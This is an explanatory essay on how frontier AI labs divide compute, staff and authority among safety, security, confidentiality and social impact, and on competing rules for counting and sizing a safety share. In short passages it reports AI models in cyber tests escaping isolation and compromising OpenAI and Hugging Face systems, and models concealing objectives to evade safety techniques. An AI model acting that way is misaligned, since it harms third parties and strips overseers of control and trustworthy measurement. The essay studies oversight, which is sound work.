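# Resources for safety, security, confidentiality and social impact before a new frontier AI model is released: how to set them and how to check them

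## What a frontier lab divides before it releases a new model

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are among the best known. These labs work on each new generation of models for months before releasing it to the public. During those months, a lab divides its resources between making the new model more capable, serving customers of its present models, and four protective purposes: safety, security, confidentiality and social impact. Outsiders see very little of how a lab does this, as Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

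### From the first experiments to release

Work on a new generation of models begins with experiments. Researchers train small models to see which ideas still work at a larger scale, use existing models to write synthetic training data, and train some models that the company never releases. Pretraining comes next, a very long run in which the new model learns from a vast amount of text and other data. This run produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Further training shapes the model, partly by fine-tuning on chosen examples and partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores. Staff test the model along the way and start to use it in their own work before the company releases it to customers.

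Over a whole model generation, experiments and other preparatory work cost more than the training run that produces the finished model, although *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) singles out training as the step that takes the most compute, meaning the processing capacity of AI chips. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates the final runs' share at 9.6 percent for OpenAI in 2024, and at 12.3 and 22.6 percent for the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax. R&D compute here includes experiments, training and internal AI agents, but not serving customers. The estimates cover only three companies and rely on assumptions about chip prices and how fully the chips were used, but the share is below a quarter in all three cases. A rule that reserves part of the final run for safety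 therefore doesn't apply to most of the spending.

Each kind of protection has its own deadline, and security's is the earliest. A thief can copy weights as soon as they exist, and later spending can't recover the copy, so the defences have to be in place before pretraining starts. Planning early also helps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends that developers do their risk management work before the final training run, when it is less of a burden.

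Other needs arise midway through development, when a test result changes what the lab has to build. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal rulebook for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that a coming OpenAI model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, OpenAI's first at that level, and reported that Astra, with the right tools, could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI needed stronger safeguards for a model it had already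 largely built.

A model can also cause harm before it is released. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI described an incident during its own cybersecurity tests. Its models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities. The models got around the controls that isolated them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Soon afterwards, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

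Some work has to wait until the model is finished, because later training changes how a model behaves and a reassuring test of a half-trained model is weak evidence about the finished one. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the evaluation group METR, lab policies commonly set timetables for testing during training, before deployment and after it. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI spreads its defences in a similar way, with isolated environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use the model, and protection against misuse once customers have it. A lab that holds money back until the last weeks can still spend it on tests and filters, or on a delay if somebody has the power to order one.

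### The resources and who controls them

A lab divides compute, staff, money, calendar time and the authority to delay a release. Compute takes most of the money. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute, $2.7 billion on inference (running trained models for customers) and $2.9 billion on everything else, including salaries. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives later figures from the S-1, the prospectus for the company's planned share sale. For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported computing and infrastructure costs of $9.7 billion for research and development and $2.4 billion for serving customers.

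Compute is also the hardest of these resources to increase quickly, even for a rich company. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still held $131 billion of it, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The limit is chips, whose supply chain Sastry and colleagues describe as dominated by a few companies at several key steps and slow to respond to demand. The price of a chip-hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Anthropic agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another.

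A lab can use the same chips to answer customers, run experiments on the next model, or search for dangerous behaviour in the present one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips. Over that year OpenAI used roughly half of its compute for R&D and half for its users. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to chips of several makes across several cloud providers. It also reports that Anthropic earned a little over two dollars of revenue for each dollar it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026, which gives a rough idea of the revenue a lab gives up when it uses chips for research or safety testing instead of customers. This is an average over the whole business, so it does not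 establish the value of one more chip-hour, but it explains why every team has to argue for its allocation.

A frontier lab's compute grows so fast that a fixed amount soon becomes a small share. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute more than quadrupled in 2025. A safety team that kept the same number of chips through such a year would end it with less than a quarter of its former share.

Staff and compute are less separate than they used to be. Anthropic told investors that its models perform more and more of its research, "including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Those models run on the same chips as experiments, so a safety researcher with a small compute allowance can run fewer experiments and also gets less help from models. Headcount is therefore a less reliable measure than it once was of how much work a team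 can do.

A lab can grant authority without spending money, and without it the other resources may achieve little. A well-funded team can find a serious fault and still watch the release go ahead. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Anthropic's arrangement operates at the level of the whole company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit in its charter, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects most of the board. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other stockholder matters, and in Mowshowitz's reading they and the employees together can overrule the trust. Someone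 judging a lab most needs to find out who has the authority to stop a particular release, and these arrangements don't settle that.

### Four purposes on one budget

Safety work aims to make a model less likely to cause harm, either through its own behaviour or through how people use it. For example, OpenAI runs alignment tests during internal use to check whether a model acts as its developers intend.

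Security protects the weights and the lab's systems from thieves and intruders, and from the lab's own models if they try to break out. In November 2026, OpenAI announced that its staff and researchers from the security company Cathedral would together use OpenAI models to attack its defences and find weak points.

Confidentiality means controlling which information, such as research methods, test results and customers' data, may leave the company and who inside may see it. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI applied these controls to four outside groups of inspectors, including METR, who work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises under rules about what they may publish and when.

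Social impact work covers effects on people and institutions, including people who never chose to use the product. For its *2026 Public Benefit Report*, Anthropic asked 81,000 users in 159 countries what they wanted from AI. The survey was large, but users are easier to reach than non-users, and asking people what they want does not measure harm.

Safety and security mostly support each other. Safeguards such as classifiers, which screen requests for signs of misuse, run alongside the model on the lab's servers. A thief who steals the weights can run the model elsewhere without these safeguards, so a security failure can undo much of the lab's safety spending in a day. Safety failures can also weaken security. Anthropic warned investors that a misaligned model at work inside the company could introduce vulnerabilities into its systems. But safety and security can also conflict, as they did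 in the Hugging Face incident. Testers had to lower the safeguards to learn what the models could do, which made the models harder to contain.

The sharper conflict is between confidentiality and outside checking. Labs have a real reason for secrecy because, as Denain and Wu point out, if most R&D compute goes on finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer could reproduce the results for a fraction of the cost. But an outsider needs some of the same records to check whether a lab tested its model properly or spent what it promised. The current compromise is embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside a lab with nearly the same access as staff. Anthropic also plans to admit them. The public then has to rely on what the evaluators are allowed to publish.

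### Inputs, outputs and outcomes

Claims about protective work can describe inputs, outputs or outcomes, which are easy to confuse. Inputs are the resources a lab uses, such as chip-hours, salaries and weeks of work. Outputs are what those resources produce, such as completed tests or a working monitor. The outcome is a lower risk of harm. Anthropic's estimate that safety took about 6 percent of its R&D compute in one week of July 2026, repeated in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, describes an input.

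Public commitments mostly concern inputs because outsiders may be able to count them. Chips are physical, and Sastry and colleagues note that computing power is much easier to measure, report and verify than data or algorithms. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026). But compute can be a poor measure of effort. Anthropic cautioned that safety research usually needs far less compute than frontier training, so the share of compute it receives does not reflect all of the company's safety work, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

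The same article has a good example of an output. In August 2026, Anthropic's monitoring system checked more than a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002 percent of them. That rate could mean that the agents very seldom tried anything dangerous, or that they did and the monitor missed it. Only further evidence, such as the results of deliberate attempts to get dangerous actions past the monitor, could show which explanation is right.

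Outcomes are even harder to measure, and the difficulty may grow as models improve. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Many social outcomes also depend on governments and other companies. A lab can therefore spend honestly and produce a lot of work without lowering the risk much, so an auditor who confirms the spending still has to check what it produced and whether that reduced the risk.

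### Why a lab might spend too little and claim too much

Labs have selfish reasons to spend on protection. Fortune's profile of Anthropic has a section titled "Safety leads to sales". The reasoning is that businesses will hesitate to give their work to a model that invents facts or obeys instructions hidden in a document. The law is another reason. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* ties the company's risk assessments to California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act, and in some cases extends those assessments to models that only its own staff use.

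Liability should work in the same direction, up to a point. Anthropic warned in its S-1 that the insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company cannot pay out more than it owns and insures, so other people bear any loss beyond that level and get most of the benefit of preventing it. This is the usual economic reason to expect companies to spend too little on preventing rare, very large harms, even when they act in good faith.

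Fixed bills add to the pressure. Kahn reports that Anthropic has committed to buying at least $475 billion of cloud computing. It must pay for much of this however little its customers use, and many of those customers can leave at short notice. A delayed release therefore reduces revenue while those bills remain due. Limits on use can also reduce sales. After Anthropic refused to allow the US government all lawful uses of its models, including mass domestic surveillance, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using them. Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could deter other customers.

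Rivals can also affect a lab's safety requirements. Since April 2025, OpenAI has reserved the right to adjust its own if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. In its 2026 policy proposals, it asked for government interventions that "shift incentives" so that safety keeps pace with capabilities, which suggests it is not satisfied with its current incentives.

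Labs are tempted to overstate what they devote to safety because they get credit for a promise immediately but don't have to supply the chips until later. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to alignment research. The pledge made news that day, long before anybody could have checked whether OpenAI kept it. A lab also chooses which projects to label as safety and which total to divide by. The temptation varies with the audience, since regulators, customers and prospective staff may want to hear that a lab spends heavily on safety, while investors may worry about the expense. Mowshowitz thought that Anthropic's prospectus played down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety.

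## Deciding what counts as safety work and keeping the accounts

Before a lab can set a safety share, meaning the part of a stated total that goes to safety work, someone has to decide which work counts and how to add it up. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on how cloud companies could help to regulate AI, separates compute accounting, which measures how much compute a customer used, from workload classification, which identifies what the customer used it for. The amount is useful on its own because no single project can have used more than the total. Inside a lab, too, counting is easier than classifying. Engineers can agree on a number of chip-hours, but sorting those hours into safety and capability takes judgment, and the people who do it usually care about the result.

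### Where to draw the line

Some of the most detailed work on this comes from people who want to slow, or "pace", AI development by limiting the compute that labs put into capability research. Such a limit would not work if a company could escape it by renaming its projects. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) therefore set three aims for a definition. First, restricting the compute for "capabilities activities" should slow AI progress substantially. Second, it should still do so if companies adjust or reframe their work to avoid the label. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a project, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

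Westover and Sheffield acknowledge that counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three aims. They propose a more complicated rule because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and allows outside access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their scheme therefore excludes some work from the capabilities total, including what they call "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these exemptions proved too hard to judge, they would consider dropping one or both. They are also less concerned about how to classify activities that use hardly any compute, since a mistake there barely changes the total.

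The definition is deliberately lopsided because Westover and Sheffield would much rather count a harmless project as capability work than let a project that speeds up AI progress pass as something else. This makes sense because, under a cap on capability work, every capability project that passes as safety frees some compute, while the opposite mistake only hurts the lab. Uncorrected mistakes will therefore mostly favor the lab. If doubtful cases count as capability work, the lab has much less to gain from stretching the safety label. The same reasoning applies to a lab that faces no cap but publishes its safety share, because generous labeling makes it look better.

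The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has a rule that sounds even stricter. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular, independently audited reports of how a lab used its compute. It counts all compute with "any positive capabilities effects" as capability, even if the same work also makes models safer. Its central examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company for any of these purposes.

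Dean and Larsen's rule classifies projects by their effects on capabilities, while Westover and Sheffield classify them by kind of activity and doubt that anyone could reliably work out which projects will end up improving capabilities. Dean and Larsen's own wording supports that doubt, because it moves from "any" to looser terms. They define non-capability R&D as work with "minimal" side effects on capability, and internal safety-related use of models as use without "significant" ones. They add that the exact definition matters little so long as labs can't use the exempt compute for work with large capability effects. But the choice of word would greatly change the accounts. Most safety research teaches something about how models work, so a literal "any" would leave almost no safety research to report. A lab that adopts the rule has to choose one of these words and explain it with examples.

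A strict definition of safety work also gives managers a reason to prefer safety research that doesn't help in building models, which is not necessarily the research that reduces risk most. Under a cap on capability research, a safety project that also improves capability has to compete with ordinary capability projects for chips, and it may lose. Even without a cap, the project adds nothing to the lab's published safety share. A lab can avoid much of this by reporting dual-effect research, meaning work that improves both safety and capability, on a separate line. Anyone enforcing a cap can count that line as capability research, and readers can still see how much safety-relevant work the lab does.

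The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, instead proposes specifying which automated AI R&D activities are likely to pose severe risks and setting a threshold for them. A lab that passed the threshold would face incentives to move resources elsewhere, for example into serving customers. This would avoid the need to decide whether a project was really safety work, but it would require analyzing the risk of each activity, which may be no easier.

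### Hard cases

Regulators face the same problem when a law applies only to models above a certain development cost or amount of compute. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes letting developers leave out of those totals any work they do only to reduce risks to society, provided it doesn't also make the model more capable. Examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning models to refuse criminal requests, and testing for national security risks. A developer claiming the exemption would have to justify it in a form an auditor could check.

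Even these examples are less clear-cut in practice. Dean and Larsen list data filtering among the central capability activities, because removing poor text from the training data usually improves the model. Removing abuse images plainly serves a different purpose, but the same program may do both.

Training on human feedback raises this difficulty on a larger scale. People compare a model's answers, and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can teach the model to refuse to help with a crime, but it also teaches the model to follow instructions, which is much of what customers pay for. A lab that trains refusals in a separate run can record that run as safety work. If one run teaches both, a cautious accountant records all of it as capability or dual-effect research.

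The overlap between alignment and capability research may be large. In a May 2026 note, *Labs' unpublishable alignment science*, Daniel Tan suggested that labs probably have a store of alignment research that they can never publish because it is too close to their capability secrets, such as how they train a model after pretraining. This is one researcher's guess, but if he is right, much of what lab staff sincerely regard as alignment research would fail a strict test of what counts as safety work.

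Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model when it produces an answer. It can help improve capabilities, even though most of its experiments look like safety work because they leave the model unchanged. For example, a team that discovers why a model fails at long calculations has also learned something about how to fix it. Labs should therefore classify a project by how its results are used. A lab can record the project as safety work at first and move it to dual-effect research when a capability team takes up the finding. Its accounts then need a way to correct earlier reports, as financial accounts do.

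Whether an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, counts as safety work also depends on its purpose. A test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon informs the decision to release it, while a coding test run on the same chips may help researchers choose between two training methods. Dean and Larsen put evaluations under internal inference, together with coding agents and a model's attempts at tasks during reinforcement learning. They then divide internal inference into capability and safety, so calling a project an "evaluation" doesn't determine which category it belongs in. Even a safety test becomes training material if the lab later trains a model on its tasks.

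Improving reliability has a weaker claim to count as safety work. A model that invents fewer facts does less harm, but it is also a better product and can work for longer without help. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, improving reliability is capability work. Reducing errors in an area such as medical advice may be worth showing separately as dual-effect research. General work on accuracy is not worth separating out, because nearly all training would then qualify.

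It is easier to decide that misuse classifiers count as safety work than to measure the resources they use. Dean and Larsen give them a separate line in the accounts, which works well when the classifier is a separate program. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method at Anthropic that is harder to account for separately. After Claude answers a customer, the system adds a short instruction for the same model to assess the conversation's safety. The output indicates whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. The model has already processed the conversation, so the check adds only the computation for the instruction and a few words of output.

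On Claude Fable 5, this check flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent. These rates depend on the stronger classifier's labels, some of which are wrong. Still, Zhang and colleagues also found large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. The compute used for self-assessment is counted as part of serving customers unless someone separates it. Anthropic uses it on top of its other safeguards. A lab that used self-assessment instead of a separate classifier would report less safeguard compute, even if it caught just as much misuse.

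Monitors that watch a lab's own AI agents are also hard to classify. They reduce the risk that an agent will do damage inside the company, but they also make managers more willing to let agents work on capability research. Dean and Larsen's safeguard line covers only checks for misuse, so a lab that spends heavily on internal monitoring should list that spending separately.

AI agents now do some safety research. It is sensible to classify an agent's compute by its task, as one would a person's time, and to reclassify it as capability work if the lab trains its next model on the agent's output. But compute is an even poorer measure of research effort when agents do the work, because chip-hours don't measure quality. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #194* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperforms on safety research tasks. If an agent needs twice as many chip-hours to reach the same result,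 the safety share of the lab's compute rises even though the lab has learned nothing more.

### Testing the label against results

Classifying work by purpose relies on what people say a project is for. Another check is whether the results differ from what a more capable model would have achieved anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) applied this check to safety benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to score and compare models. Across dozens of models, scores on many of these benchmarks correlated highly with general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the compute used in training. A company could therefore train a larger model and present its higher safety score as progress in safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". The paper proposes defining safety research as a set of goals that researchers can measurably separate from general gains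 in capability.

The finding is about benchmarks and doesn't settle how to classify a particular project. A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, since giving fewer false answers may matter for safety even if every larger model does it better. But the correlation undermines a rising score as evidence that the safety budget achieved something. A lab that wants to use such a score should compare it with the score of an equally capable model that didn't get the safety training.

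*Safetywashing* is also an early study in a fast-moving field, and the models it studied date from 2024 or earlier. The concern remained a year later, when Casper and colleagues cited the prevalence of safetywashing as one reason it is hard to tell when an activity only reduces risk. This is partly why they ask for a written, auditable justification.

### Accounting rules

The exemption for risk reduction is one of seven principles that Casper and colleagues propose. The broadest is to count all the money and compute that a developer uses on the way to the final system, including preparatory work and work that turned out to be unnecessary. This closes what they call the distillation loophole. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model, and it is cheap if the cost of the teacher isn't counted. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely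 quoted budget of $6 million left out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a more powerful model that DeepSeek used to make it.

Omissions like this matter more than they used to. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, written with policy staff at Google DeepMind, pretraining took 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers now also rely heavily on distillation, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning, all of which can use a lot of compute. Leaving out that compute makes a model look smaller to a regulator. It also makes a lab look safer, because undercounting capability work inflates the share that appears to go to safety.

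Four more of the principles cover what goes into a report and how to keep it from being misleading. Developers should count resources they buy or obtain through partnerships, but not free, open resources. An exception may be necessary for resources the developer itself released recently, for example in the preceding six months. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and leave it out of the count. Developers may use reasonable estimates when exact figures are unavailable. They should submit an itemized report that gives each activity's purpose, any claim to an exemption, the calculation and the resulting figure. Regulators should revise the standards regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

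The remaining principle is to set separate thresholds for cost and for compute. Human-written training data is expensive but takes no compute to produce, while machine-generated text costs little but takes a lot of compute, so a developer could shift from one to the other to stay below a single threshold. Similarly, a lab that commits a share of its budget to safety could meet that commitment with salaries and grants while its safety researchers wait for compute.

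Labs use several makes and generations of chip, and a new chip can do several times as much work in an hour as an old one, so a lab has to convert its chip hours to a common unit before adding them up. Labs usually multiply the hours on each type of chip by a fixed ratio to one reference chip, often the Nvidia H100, and add up the resulting H100-equivalents. If safety researchers have 1,000 hours on H100s and capability researchers have 1,000 hours on a chip that does three times as much work per hour, safety has half of the raw hours but only a quarter of the compute. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their ratios, which would expose a lab that gave its safety teams the old hardware and reported raw hours.

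No ratio is exact. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that the same chips can perform very differently depending on the software and infrastructure around them. A lab can't remove this error, but it can use the same ratios in every report, so that a change in the safety share reflects a change in the work.

Dean and Larsen give idle compute its own line in the accounts, which covers spare machines, downtime and new equipment not yet in service. This prevents a lab from counting chips that it reserved for safety but left unused. Safety compute should include only the hours that safety projects used, and the unused part of any reservation should count as idle.

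Casper and colleagues leave human labor out of their definition of development, so a lab needs a separate rule for counting staff. The main difficulty is counting people who serve several teams, such as an engineer who keeps the computing cluster running for safety researchers and everybody else. The fairest method is probably to divide people's time, so that someone who spends two days in five on monitoring counts as 0.4 of a safety post, and to list general infrastructure staff separately. The lab should report the staff share next to the compute share and never combine the two, because there is no convincing way to convert staff time into computing power.

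A lab should record grants to outside safety researchers once, in the money accounts, when it pays them. Free use of the lab's models is harder to value. The researchers' requests run alongside those of paying customers, and under Dean and Larsen's definitions they would probably count as serving customers. A lab that wants credit for this free use should report what the compute cost. At Anthropic's recent ratio of revenue to compute spending, using the sale price instead could make the figure about twice as large.

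### One set of accounts and four safety shares

Dean and Larsen illustrate their scheme with accounts for a hypothetical lab that isn't holding back. Serving customers takes 19 percent of compute, and customer use that feeds back into training takes another 2 percent. Safeguard classifiers take 4 percent, capability R&D 64 percent and non-capability R&D 4 percent, while 7 percent is idle. The sources are inconsistent about the 2 percent. A caption in the blog version by Larsen and Dean (2026) includes it in the 19 percent, but the accounts add up to 100 percent only if it is separate. The proposal's website gives the capability figure as 66 percent, which is the sum of 64 and 2.

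A lab with these accounts could truthfully announce a safety share of 4, 5.9, 8 or 11.1 percent. The table shows how it would get each figure and how the figure changes in two other situations. In the first, customer use doubles, classifiers double with it and everything else stays the same. The second is the AI Futures Project's example of a lab that has moved compute away from capability research. That lab gives 51 percent to customers, 11 percent to classifiers, 19 percent to capability R&D and 11 percent to other R&D, and again has 7 percent idle.

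| What the lab divides | Example accounts | Customer use doubles | Compute moved from capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other R&D, by all compute | 4.0% (4/100) | 3.2% (4/125) | 11.0% (11/100) |
| Other R&D, by all R&D | 5.9% (4/68) | 5.9% (4/68) | 36.7% (11/30) |
| Other R&D and classifiers, by all compute | 8.0% (8/100) | 9.6% (12/125) | 22.0% (22/100) |
| Other R&D and classifiers, by all R&D and classifiers | 11.1% (8/72) | 15.8% (12/76) | 53.7% (22/41) |

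The 4 percent figure falls when the lab gains customers, even if its safety researchers have as much compute as before. The 5.9 percent figure doesn't, so it is the best of the four for judging how a lab divides its research. Anthropic's published estimate of about 6 percent takes the same form. But the 5.9 percent figure would be the same for a lab with no misuse classifiers. Its total also omits the customer use that feeds training, although including it would lower the share only slightly, to 5.7 percent.

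Adding the classifiers gives 8 percent, but this figure combines research with the compute used to check customers. If customer use doubles, it rises to 9.6 percent without any new research. The 11.1 percent figure is the hardest to defend because it includes the classifiers, which the lab needs because it has customers, but leaves the rest of the compute for customers out of the total.

Shares of R&D can also exaggerate a change. In the reallocated accounts, other R&D grows from 4 to 11 percent of all compute, a little less than threefold. Its share of R&D grows more than sixfold, mainly because capability research shrinks. Both changes may be welcome, but only the growth from 4 to 11 percent gives safety researchers more chips.

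All these calculations assume that non-capability R&D is safety research. Larsen and Dean equate the two, but their definition covers any R&D with little effect on capability, which might include minor product work. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests a simpler division into AI R&D, safety R&D and serving customers, which has a separate category for safety but no obvious place for classifiers. The example accounts also have no line for internal inference, so the compute used by AI agents that do research is presumably included in the two R&D lines.

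The larger uncertainty is dual-effect research, which makes models both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen's rule puts it into the 64 percent. If it made up 4 of those 64 points, a lab with a looser definition would report 8 of 68 points as safety work, or 11.8 percent of R&D, twice the strict figure for the same work. A lab can make its figure clear by publishing every spending line, with dual-effect research listed separately, and stating which lines it added together to get its safety share.

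## How large the safety share should be and who gives up the compute

A lab can't add much compute in the months before a release, so more compute for safety research has to come from serving customers or from capability research. Public proposals usually set either a minimum for safety, which lets the lab choose what to cut, or a cap on capability research, which lets it choose where the freed chips go.

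### The proposed sizes

The best-known figure is one third. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least that share of their AI R&D budgets on safety and ethical use. This is a share of spending, not compute, and it covers work well beyond what most labs call safety research. It includes reducing bias and defending society against AI-enabled attacks, as well as interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities.

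The paper gives good reasons for a large increase. It cites estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications were about safety. Bengio and colleagues doubted that larger models would solve the open problems by themselves, and they judged that preparing too late would be far worse than preparing too early. But these reasons don't show that the share should be one third, and the paper gives no calculation for that number. It describes the share as comparable to the companies' funding for capabilities, but capabilities would still get twice as much if they took the other two thirds.

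The AI Futures Project instead asks how much capability research to permit. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggested requiring labs to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research and everything else. The example lab in the project's later accounts has 7 percent of its chips idle, so the rule would have to exclude idle chips from the total.

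By November the project had turned to a single cap. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems improving AI faster and faster) by a year. They call this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. Their colleague Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive).

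In Dean and Larsen's illustration, most of the compute freed by a cap on capability research goes to customers, so the cap protects people mainly by gaining time. Such a cap is some way from adoption. A bill introduced in California in December 2026 contains one (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Analyzing SB 27*). But *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI*, by Oscar, reports that a panel of forecasters gave only a 19 percent chance that deliberate slowing of any kind will delay by a year or more the arrival of AI that outperforms top experts.

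The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes a compromise. Labs would devote 25 percent of their compute to safety by the time a model scores 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and a larger share after that. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put the record at 174 in November 2026. The 25 percent is the midpoint of an estimate that safety makes up 20 to 30 percent of a nuclear plant's capital costs. To estimate the danger, ptd compares the Chernobyl disaster, which cost $700 billion, with what is arguably the worst AI attack so far, which cost $3 billion to $6 billion. If danger doubles with every 5 points on the index, as ptd assumes, models would reach Chernobyl's scale at a score between 203 and 208.

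ptd admits that the scaling is crude and that 25 percent isn't enough, but hopes that a modest commitment would set a precedent. The nuclear comparison is weak in any case. A plant's safety budget pays mostly for engineering that people already understand, which is a poor guide to the cost of solving open research problems.

### Arguments over fixed shares

When a lab's compute grows quickly, a fixed safety share grows just as quickly. At the rate OpenAI grew in 2025, a safety team with a constant share would have to find good uses for more than four times as many chips within a year. Few teams can hire and train people that quickly, and a team that has to use up a quota will run experiments that aren't worth running. AI agents help by running experiments, but somebody still has to choose the questions and check the answers. A lab can partly address these problems by phasing in the minimum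 share and lending spare chips to outside researchers.

Even a team with enough people gets less from each additional chip. Nobody has measured how much less, but Gan (2026) makes a plausible guess in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, an economic model of the choice between safety, capability and customers. In the model, half of what a lab learns about safety needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by 21 percent, and raising it from 5 to 25 percent speeds it up by 62 percent.

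Diminishing returns are a reason not to expect too much from a large safety share, but they don't justify a small one. Capability research has diminishing returns too, so a lab loses little progress when it gives up the first few percentage points of its compute. The right split depends on how much the last chip-hour adds in each use. A lab that gives safety 5 percent and capability research 50 percent would need a strong reason to think those last hours are equally valuable.

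Relabelling is harder to answer. A lab that must devote a minimum share of compute to safety can meet the requirement with projects it would have run anyway. Westover and Sheffield's remedy is to count doubtful work as capability research, but this depends on someone outside the lab applying the rule. Lifland and colleagues would avoid disputes over classification by requiring labs to publish all the code and outputs from their safety compute, with limited exceptions. A lab has little reason to pass off capability research as safety work if its rivals can read the results. The exceptions would need careful drafting, because tests of whether a model can help build a weapon are plainly safety work, but some of their results are dangerous to publish.

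Revenue from customers funds a lab's safety research along with everything else. A lab that falls behind may lose customers, and with them the money and influence it hoped to use for safety. This is a serious objection to one lab acting alone, or to taking all the compute for safety from customers. It is weaker against a cap on every lab, because no lab would then fall behind the others. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, customers get 51 percent of compute instead of 19, so revenue could even rise for a while if customers want that much more of a slowly improving model.

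Finally, a fixed percentage doesn't adjust to how dangerous the next model is. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues for limits on R&D compute that change over time, because a pause doesn't maximize the time available when capabilities are most critical. IFP's proposed risk threshold would also adapt to the danger. A lab that crossed it could use the freed resources to serve customers and to make further automation safer, including through work on society's resilience. Lifland and colleagues would keep the percentages but let the government adjust them as it measures capabilities.

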